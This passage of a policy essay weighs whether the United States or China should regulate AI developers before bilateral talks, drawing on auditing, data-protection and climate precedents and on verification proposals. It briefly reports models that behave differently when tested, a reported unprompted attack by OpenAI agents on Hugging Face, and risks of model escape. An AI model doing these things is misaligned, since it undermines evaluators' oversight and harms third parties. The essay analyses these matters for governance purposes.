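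More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December 2022 the board announced that it had received complete access, which lifted the immediate threat of delisting. China had met the condition on access, but in May 2023 the board reported that in seven of the eight audits, the firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. An AI audit law could likewise satisfy a demand for access without showing that developers' models were safe.

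Congress had asked a question that the PCAOB could answer with yes or no, and set a deadline after which Chinese companies would lose access to American stock exchanges. Beijing could not easily attach such a penalty to the August 2026 demand, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. Some companies also avoided the American inspections by delisting. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would end the inspectors' claim to their files.

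The PCAOB inspected the auditors rather than the companies they audited. Governments could do the same for AI by letting a rival's inspectors examine how an auditor had tested a developer, without entering the developer's offices. But the auditor's files could describe weaknesses in American models, so Washington would probably refuse on the same secrecy grounds as Beijing had.

### Europe's test of American data protection

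The European Union has judged American rules by their effect. Companies can send personal data freely out of the EU only if the European Commission finds that the receiving country protects the data adequately. In the 2015 Schrems case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent". The receiving country may use different methods from the EU's, but they must be effective in practice.

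By that standard, the court struck down the Commission's 2000 finding that an arrangement called Safe Harbour was adequate. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American intelligence agencies could collect more data than was strictly necessary and Europeans had no proper way to challenge the collection. In October 2022, Joe Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance and led to the creation of a review court inside the Justice Department. The Commission accepted the new arrangement in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

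An American president could take some encouragement from this, because the Commission accepted an executive order as part of its proof without waiting for Congress to pass a new privacy law. The arrangement covers only American companies that sign up to privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission can punish those that break their promises. A voluntary AI accord might be stronger evidence if each company made public commitments and a regulator could fine it for breaking them.

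But the first two findings lasted only 15 years and four years, and the third depends on an order that any president can cancel. A finding of equivalence would have to lapse if the rules it relied on were no longer in force, and someone would need to keep checking that they were.

The EU's Court of Justice could overrule the European Commission, which wanted data to keep flowing to the United States. If Chinese officials alone decided whether American AI rules were equivalent to China's, no independent court could correct them, and American officials judging China's rules would also have political reasons to favour one answer. Americans also complained that the EU judged US spying more strictly than spying by its own members, whose national security is largely outside EU law. Beijing and Washington could avoid that complaint only by applying the same test to both countries.

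Illinois's AI law lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds the federal requirements, including audits, substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. The agency must update its list of qualifying federal documents if one no longer qualifies. The clause covers only federal rules, so Chinese rules cannot qualify, but two governments could use the same method of comparing named duties one by one.

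### Checks that protect secrets

A comparison of laws shows what developers must do, but a rival would also want evidence that they do it. Public documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. Developers in California already publish safety frameworks and model reports, and Illinois will require machine-readable risk summaries so that outsiders can check them more easily. However, developers can redact trade secrets, and the redactions can prevent outsiders from judging whether a test was any good.

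Outsiders can also test released models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. An American laboratory can download these and check whether a model helps with a cyberattack. Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude, because Anthropic keeps its weights secret and bars users in China. As long as that continues, Washington can gather much better evidence about Chinese models than Beijing can about American ones.

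Researchers have proposed a way to test a model without revealing its weights. The two governments would agree on a test program and inspect its code. The developer would load its encrypted model into a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. The program would run there and release only the scores and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The developer could later use the hash to show that the model serving customers was the one that was tested.

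Both governments would have to trust the chip, however. Chinese regulators have already summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20, and American officials would be unlikely to trust a Chinese chip either. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A good test of whether a model can help design a weapon may contain dangerous information, so a government might not want to show the questions to a rival.

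Checking training is harder still. A developer could keep a log of the work its chips have done, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces on a trusted computer at the developer's site to see whether the results match. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of entries false, 300 checks would catch the developer about 95% of the time. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks would catch the developer about 3% of the time. The method is therefore much better at exposing a large hidden training run than a brief one, and it cannot detect work on chips the developer never declared.

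*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested by serious attempts to break them.

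Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed grades of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest grade resembles the limited outside testing that developers already arrange. The highest would be strong enough to support a treaty, with continuous checks designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors.

A government that demands regulation before talks wants to know whether a binding rule exists, whether developers obey it and whether the auditor has real access. The text of the law, a published audit report and an interview with the auditor could show most of this without new chips or foreign inspectors at the developers. The government doesn't need treaty-grade checks, which would require hardware and procedures that the two rivals could design together only through talks.

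### Certifying governments instead of companies

A neutral body could also judge whether each government regulates its developers properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license and inspect its own developers, so China and the United States would not have to send inspectors to each other's companies. The organization would check that each country's rules and enforcement met an agreed minimum standard.

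The proposal also gave countries a reason to seek a certificate. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries AI chips or other specialised inputs. For the two rivals, export controls would become a penalty for failing a common test rather than a measure used by one against the other. Either rival could still suspect the organisation of bias, and the scheme would not cover military AI.

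Trager and colleagues took the idea from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, sends assessors to examine a country's laws and separately rates how well those laws work in practice. The United States and China both belong to the task force and have let foreign assessors publish critical reports on how they supervise their banks and other private firms.

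Trager's proposal was an early design, and governments have not created the organisation it described. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Trager, his 2023 co-author Ben Harack and others, examines which AI agreements states could check. The network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened without China in 2024 has run joint tests of models, but it does not certify national laws. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss AI, but gave neither the power to judge national rules. The Financial Action Task Force wrote its standards before it rated countries' laws. A certifier of AI regulation would also need a standard, and the United States and China have not begun to write one.

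## Refusing domestic rules until the rival is bound

Some American opponents of regulation would reverse the order that the Chinese essay demanded and have China bind its AI developers before the United States binds its own.

According to this argument, safety rules slow developers down, so a country that imposes them will lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. Losing the lead to China would be worse for the United States than the accidents and misuse the rules might prevent, and China must therefore accept limits first.

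### Sacks and Trump on falling behind China

David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", has publicly made most of this argument. In August 2026 he wrote that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues for testing and approval, which would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He has also estimated the American lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

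Trump warned in July against coming second to China, and in September he rejected Amodei's call for slower development with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and in another post that autumn he called the fear that AI would destroy the world a "Hoax". Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes both posts.

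In these statements neither man offers to regulate once China does, and both could keep opposing American rules even if Beijing bound its developers. Sacks also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which here means seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. That objection would be just as strong if Chinese developers faced the same rules, and the queues would be just as long. Trump's faith in a strong president doesn't depend on China either. He came closest to making an offer on 20 November, when he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi.

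### How much the proposed rules would slow developers

Sacks had some reason to expect queues. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had proposed in June that models pass inspections before release, as aircraft do, and that a government agency be able to block a model's release.

The draft bill that Anthropic later gave to members of Congress is much milder. It would make the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside reviews, but they would not need permission to release a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by going to a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that the model could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk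 would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No incident disclosed by the leading developers has done that much harm.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. But the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill as introduced would not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. The major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test would probably take up staff time and reduce their secrecy somewhat, but slow them down only a little.

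Amodei's proposals of 30 November would cause a longer delay. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as before. Work that takes them 90 days during the wait would have taken 60 with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. If the new model tripled their speed, they would lose 60. With two such waits a year, they would lose two to four months annually, a large part of the lead Sacks describes. The loss grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait is most necessary.

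### Whether a slower United States would lose its lead

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* ChinaTalk's writer would add two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The leading American developers also have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that this alone should give them a 13-month lead, and that distillation shortens it by about six and a half months.

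If those estimates are right, some American delays would delay China too. For example, if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to distill it, and the gap might hardly change. But a rule requiring this would not slow development inside American companies, so it would do little about accidents during training.

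Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months and each doubling adds the same amount, a doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Halving the computing power of American developers would then leave them a little under four months ahead. But the conversion is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in November 2025, estimated that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years. By that estimate, halving it would reduce the lead by about three and a half to seven months, and seven months is the entire lead that Epoch measured. The essay concluded that safety rules would have too small an effect on the race to matter, which is plausible for audits and disclosure but less so for drastic limits on computing power.

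Other evidence suggests a smaller lead. Hindustan Times cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at just 2.7%, though a small gap in scores can still represent months of work. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, holding back American models will no longer delay China much, but China will also fall further behind.

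Sacks is only partly right that China will not adopt the same constraints. China already requires security assessments of popular chatbots before launch, though it does not require tests for catastrophic capabilities. Kahn adds that China's rules on labelling AI-made content are stricter than American ones. Anyone who wants China bound before the United States acts therefore has to specify which rules they mean.

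They would also have to say how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington, and nobody had a clear answer. She found that when test scores show China behind, many point to its researchers or electricity supply. She replies that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, and that electricity can't replace missing chips. She warns that without an agreed number, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

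### Whether losing the lead would be worse

The reverse condition also depends on how bad it would be for China to lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls Amodei's case that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country must lead in and for how long, and how a slightly better model would overcome a rival's strengths in manufacturing, energy and logistics. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those strengths irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

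Amodei's best answer is that AI now helps build the next generation of AI. If that process speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. But a speedup like that would also leave less time to notice that a model was out of control, which strengthens the case for safety rules.

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than an AI catastrophe could still support a domestic rule if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by much more than it raises the chance of a Chinese lead. Suppose a rule lowers the first chance by two percentage points and raises the second by half a point. The rule is a mistake only if losing the lead would be more than four times as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but people who argue for binding the rival first usually leave them out.

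### Amodei's alternative

Amodei accepts that the lead matters but draws a different conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

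He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order, so none is a precondition for another. But he also warned, as Qian quotes him, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He would therefore accept a weaker form of the reverse condition, in which the United States can slow down without waiting for China, but only by as much as its lead.

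That explains why he wants tighter export controls along with domestic rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, set out five principles for American legislation:

- developers assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models;
- evaluators work inside the companies;
- developers observe the 60-to-90-day wait;
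- the government can block training or use of a model whose capabilities have outrun its safeguards.

Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and to act against distillation. He wrote that this combination would give the country "the best of both worlds", according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

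The plan's chip controls have political support. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push to add stricter controls to the year-end defence bill. The domestic rules are less settled, even within Anthropic's own proposals. Its draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing on 30 November that federal law should be a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Some members of Congress want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

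The problem that the reverse condition describes between countries also exists between companies, as Anthropic's conduct shows. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and plans to try a waiting period before using new models in research. But Infocom reports that this wait will be 14 days, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, which a law would prevent by making them all wait. China and the United States have no common legislature that could impose such a rule on both.

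### The charges of containment and self-interest

ChinaTechNews (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's September essay by calling for cooperation and warning against fear-mongering and confrontation. Alberto quotes a harsher response from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to keep China out of global AI governance.

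The charge of containment is largely accurate for the chip controls, because Amodei and Anthropic state that aim themselves. Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The charge does not fit Amodei's domestic proposals, which would bind American developers. The Chinese writer had asked for a third-party audit of American companies, and Amodei wants Congress to require something similar. But he also wants the chip restrictions that Beijing most resents, so Chinese officials would have little reason to welcome the package as a concession.

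Amodei's commercial interest is harder to assess. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before he published his legislative principles. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man asking everyone to slow down ran the company that was winning the race. Slowing development does favour the leading company, because it makes it harder for others to catch up. Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, before either essay. He said he tried to design rules that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones, and noted that many of these rules exempted companies below a certain size. Those exemptions protect small firms but don't help a large competitor catch up with Anthropic. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show whether audits or waiting periods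 would work.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It later passed 1,300 signatures. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research. By IFP's summary, they called on the US government to build the capacity to pace that research through international coordination.

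So they wanted Washington to acquire the means of slowing AI before it decided whether to use them. They wanted any slowdown to be international and, like supporters of the reverse condition, did not ask American developers to slow down alone. But they wanted the government to start preparing immediately, since preparation reduces the lead only slightly. IFP, for instance, recommended that American officials use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

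Others questioned whether a slowdown had to be international from the start. In *America First*, mtslive observed that the need for a deal rests on the assumption that China could otherwise overtake the United States. AI Futures Project had recently published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but in August it wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that it might be better to start at home and expand from there, partly because slower American progress would also slow China.

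### Climate policy from 1997 to 2014

The United States has already tried the reverse condition on climate change. In a 1992 UN convention, developed countries agreed to lead in limiting greenhouse gases. In 1995, governments decided that the next agreement would add no new commitments for developing countries, including China.

In July 1997, five months before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any agreement that limited the emissions of developed countries unless developing countries also accepted specific, scheduled limits in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so Bill Clinton knew the Senate would reject one that ignored the resolution.

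The Kyoto Protocol did not meet the senators' terms. It assigned the United States a target 7% below its 1990 emissions, averaged over 2008 to 2012, and gave China no limit. Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected it, citing its exemption for countries such as China and India and its cost to the American economy. In the same letter he dropped a campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. As with Sacks and Trump, it is doubtful that binding China would have been enough to win Bush's support, since he also objected to the cost.

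The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2014, and it passed the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. The Senate's condition did not bring China under any limit. Byrd and Hagel had still identified a serious gap in the treaty, which American membership would not have closed.

The United States and China announced climate targets together in 2014, after each had begun to act at home. China had opened trial carbon markets in several cities and provinces. In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration proposed limits on power plant emissions under a law that Congress had passed decades earlier. On 12 November Obama and Xi announced their countries' targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions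 around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

Neither target depended on the other, so the announcement was looser than a reciprocal commitment. The targets were also far from equal, since China's emissions could keep rising for 16 years. The announcement would not have satisfied the Byrd-Hagel resolution, but it let each leader show critics at home that the other country was acting too. Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, nearly 200 countries likewise set their own targets.

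The American half proved fragile. The Supreme Court suspended the power-plant rule in 2016, and Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement in both of his terms. By 2024 American emissions had fallen by about a fifth from 2005, far too little to put the country on track for its 2025 target. China did not abandon its own target in response. According to its official statistics, non-fossil sources already supplied close to 20% of its energy in 2024.

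### Where the climate comparison fails

Global warming depends on every country's emissions, so most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to others. With AI rules, more of the benefit stays in the country that adopts them. If an American audit stops a model from attacking computer networks, American hospitals and banks are among the first to benefit, whatever China does. Regulating first is therefore easier to justify for AI than it was for climate.

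Slowing AI development also affects the rival differently than cutting oil use does. When one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries may burn more, whereas a slowdown by American AI companies leaves Chinese developers with less to distill. Washington can also restrict the chips that Chinese developers need, but it had no comparable way to limit China's use of coal.

The danger of falling behind, however, is greater with AI. A country that cut its emissions before its rivals might lose some factories, but it did not risk a sudden military disadvantage. If a lead in AI is as fragile and decisive as supporters of binding the rival first think, they have a stronger case than the senators had in 1997.

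The emissions targets that Obama and Xi announced on the same day in 2014 were 11 and 16 years away, and outsiders could estimate progress in tonnes from fuel statistics. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time, and governments have no agreed unit for the danger a model poses. Beijing and Washington could still announce their own testing rules together, but each would find it much harder than in 2014 to tell how much the other had promised.

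## The arguments for and against regulation first

A government could accept that AI developers need regulation and still see no reason to delay talks with a rival until it has passed rules. It could also regulate its own companies first without demanding that the rival do the same. Most of the arguments below support either requiring regulation at home before talks or demanding it of the rival, but not both.

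### Promising what companies will do

Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher, sees a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. Companies, universities and safety researchers hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks, while governments make policy and manage crises. One argument for regulating first starts from that gap:

1. A useful agreement on AI limits would contain promises about what private developers will do.
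2. A government can keep such promises only if it can find out what its developers are doing and can stop them.
3. A government that does not regulate its developers can do neither.
4. So it should regulate them before it negotiates limits.

The third premise goes too far, because governments can stop a company without an AI law. The US government did so with its June 2026 directive against Anthropic, and China's government has more such powers. Wang and Gewirtz, two writers on Chinese technology and politics, note that it has blocked purchases of Nvidia chips, restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers and ordered that Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI startup, be undone. They add that nobody in China doubts that the state would win a struggle with a company.

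But if the two governments agreed that no developer would train a model above a certain size, Washington would have no routine way of learning about a violation, though it could probably punish one it heard about.

Even so, a government needs this knowledge by the time its promise takes effect, which may be long after talks begin. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law needed for inspections of private chemical plants until October 1998, and inspectors did not start visiting those plants until 2000, three years after ratification. The law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the Convention does not contain, so other members got less than the treaty required.

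The argument therefore supports a requirement that a state sets for itself before it signs limits. It also justifies asking a rival to show, before an agreement takes effect, that it can keep its promises, but it doesn't justify refusing to meet.

### Asking others for restraint

The Chinese essay of August 2026 relied mainly on a different argument. If American companies can send back users' data without their knowledge while Washington says nothing, Yuyuan Tantian wrote, then American talk of "safety boundaries" is empty. The writer also treated the June executive order on voluntary testing as a retreat. In premises:

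1. Washington asks Beijing to restrict dangerous models.
2. Washington does not impose the same restrictions on American developers.
3. A government cannot credibly ask a rival to accept restrictions that it does not impose at home.
4. So Washington should regulate its own developers first.

Trump has done little to rebut the second premise. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that around the September summit Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

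The third premise is doubtful as a general rule, because a hypocritical request can still be worth granting. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while almost every other country promises not to acquire them. Most governments accepted these unequal terms because they wanted their neighbours to make the same promise and the treaty offered them civilian nuclear technology. Similarly, the Chinese government has its own reasons to stop criminals from using Chinese models to attack computer networks, whatever the US government requires of OpenAI.

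A defender of the argument can answer that if Washington lets American companies sell a model with some dangerous capability but wants China to withhold a similar one, Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that Washington cares more about competition than danger. China also has models close to the American ones, so it has less reason to accept unequal terms than countries without nuclear weapons had in 1968, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

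This reply supports a narrower rule, that a government should itself follow any restriction it proposes to others. An American negotiator who wants China to test models for help with biological weapons would need a binding American test for the same thing, but not American laws on everything else. The rule also applies to China, which doesn't require independent safety audits of its own frontier developers and so would be in a weak position to demand them from the United States.

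### Regulation as a sign of good faith

1. Regulation costs a government something, because its developers lose time and money.
2. A government that did not want an agreement would not pay that cost.
3. So a government that regulates first shows that it wants an agreement.

The second premise fails whenever a government has enough domestic reasons to regulate, as the earlier model of a target's choice showed. Chinese commentary suggests another difficulty, that a suspicious audience can find a selfish reason for almost any restraint. On 4 June, Anthropic called for AI laboratories to slow or pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. On 19 September, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that Amodei and others calling for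 a slowdown wanted only to slow the companies catching up with them.

Both comments were about companies, which can call for a pause without giving up much. A law would be harder to dismiss, especially if it placed most of its burden on the strongest American developers and nothing new on Chinese ones. Compulsory inspections of Anthropic and OpenAI would meet both conditions, but Amodei's legislative package includes chip controls, which would place a new burden on Chinese developers.

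Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who visited China in 2026, proposed a smaller gesture in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. He said Washington could state before the September summit that its chip rules are not meant to interfere with joint research on AI safety. The United States would give up almost nothing by saying this, so the statement would reveal little about American intentions, but it might let some researchers work together again.

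A state shows most clearly that it wants an agreement when it regulates its AI developers voluntarily. If it regulates after a rival publicly demands it, the rival can't tell whether the state wanted an agreement or gave in to pressure. A government therefore has a reason to make regulating its own developers a precondition for talks, and a reason not to publicly demand the same of its rival.

### Safety if the talks fail

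1. AI accidents and misuse can harm the country where the developer is based.
2. Compulsory testing, reporting and audits make that harm less likely.
3. They do so whether or not a rival adopts them.
4. So a country should adopt them without waiting for its rival.

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents illustrates the first premise, since Hugging Face is also an American company. The second has much less evidence. The Illinois audits have not started, and no country has required such audits of frontier developers for long enough to measure their effect. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk depends on choices developers make, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but an auditor might check the paperwork and miss a developer's bad choice. Anyone who fears losing the lead to China would also count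 the delay caused by regulation as a drawback.

The rules don't have to work very well to be worthwhile, though. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose audits cost American developers $500 million a year and the incident they guard against would cost $200 billion. The audits would pay for themselves if they lowered the annual chance of that incident by a quarter of a percentage point.

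This is a good reason to regulate at home but a poor reason to delay talks. If audits are worth having whatever the rival does, a government can order them and negotiate at the same time. It also can't easily use the argument to demand that the rival regulate first. It would benefit from fewer accidents at Chinese companies, but talks might be the best way to prevent them.

### The cost of waiting

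The simplest objection to a precondition is about time:

1. AI capabilities that threaten both countries are growing quickly.
2. Talks could reduce the danger.
3. A precondition delays talks until a legislature or ministry has acted.
4. So a precondition leaves both countries in greater danger.

Amodei made a similar argument about companies. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that they should set standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. In September he thought agents able to do the damage he described might exist within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. The first compulsory American audits, in Illinois, begin in January 2028. If Beijing refused to talk until they were under way, talks would start at least three months after the end of his forecast period.

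But talks may not reduce the danger much. According to Mills, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the September summit produced "no specific new AI developments". The 2024 Geneva meeting did not lead to a second round. If officials are only going to read prepared statements to each other, delaying the talks would do little harm, and requiring regulation first might at least produce a law.

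But neither government can know how useful talks would be without holding some. A meeting takes a few days of officials' time, and either side can still refuse to sign anything. If they refuse to meet, the two governments might have no working contact when an accident happens. These points count against requiring the rival to regulate before talks, and equally against a state putting off talks until it has regulated its own companies. Waiting for the rival to regulate first has a similar problem, because domestic accidents become more dangerous in the meantime.

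### Warnings without regulation

Many of the people involved have treated a channel for AI incidents as something governments can set up immediately. Xiao suggested starting with emergency contacts. Bessent said in November that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, presented it as one of the summit's results and said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Their shared assumption can be set out briefly:

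1. An incident channel needs named officials on each side and an understanding about when to call.
2. Neither of these requires a law about AI developers.
3. So governments can open a channel before they regulate.

China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place within their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the two countries needed neither a new law nor a new institution to begin.

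A channel is useful only if officials have information to pass on, and the list leaves this out. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been Chinese, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had no explanation to offer for a week.

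American reporting rules would not reliably close that gap, because the deadlines in the state laws range from 72 hours to 15 days and the reports go to state officials rather than federal ones. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

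Still, a poorly informed channel is better than none, and using it would show officials which rules they lack. If Washington could not answer an urgent Chinese question because a company withheld its records, Congress would have a specific reason to require disclosure. This argument refutes the demand that regulation come before any talks, but a state could still set itself a modest requirement, such as a rule that developers report serious incidents to the federal government within hours.

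### Giving away a bargaining chip

1. A rival would pay for limits on our developers.
2. Once we impose those limits for nothing, we cannot sell them.
3. So we should wait and trade them for limits on the rival's developers.

It is unclear whether the first premise is true of China. The Chinese writer offered only talks in exchange for American regulation. On 13 September an editorial in Global Times attacked what it saw as Amodei's plan to hold China back and then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* reports that the newspaper called it a delusion to discuss global AI safety while containing China. If Beijing agreed, it would offer nothing in return for American restraint as long as the chip controls lasted. But a week after the editorial, Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue while those controls were still in force, so the editorial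 was a poor guide to what Beijing would accept.

Another problem with the second premise is that a government can regulate its developers and still withhold information from a rival. Congress could require audits and let negotiators decide whether China sees any of the findings. Washington could also trade other things, above all chips. Labenz would exchange chips, and perhaps some chipmaking knowledge, for Chinese expertise in batteries, solar energy and robotics. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on AI safety, particularly if governments come to rely on features in the chips to verify agreements. He allows that the controls may still be worthwhile. Whether or not they are, Washington's bargaining power over chips doesn't depend on leaving American developers unregulated.

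The premises are more convincing for rules whose main effect is to slow a country down. If the United States alone imposed Amodei's waiting period on its developers, China would get slower American progress without conceding anything. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the belief that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down "complete BS". Labenz also thinks it is wrong. If they are right, going first would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than American officials fear, but Congress would be relying on their judgment of Chinese intentions.

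The argument therefore gives a state reason not to impose burdensome limits on itself before negotiating, but it is a weak objection to audits and incident reports. It also helps explain why a state told to regulate first might refuse even if it intends to regulate eventually.

### Reformers accused of helping a rival

1. Legislators and voters distrust a policy that an adversary publicly demands.
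2. A rival's demand for AI rules lets opponents say that supporters of those rules are helping the rival.
3. So the demand makes the rules less likely to pass.

American politicians were making accusations of this kind in the autumn of 2026. The public broadcaster KPBS reported that, two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Senator Ted Cruz has said he is concerned that China is running an undercover campaign to turn Americans against AI.

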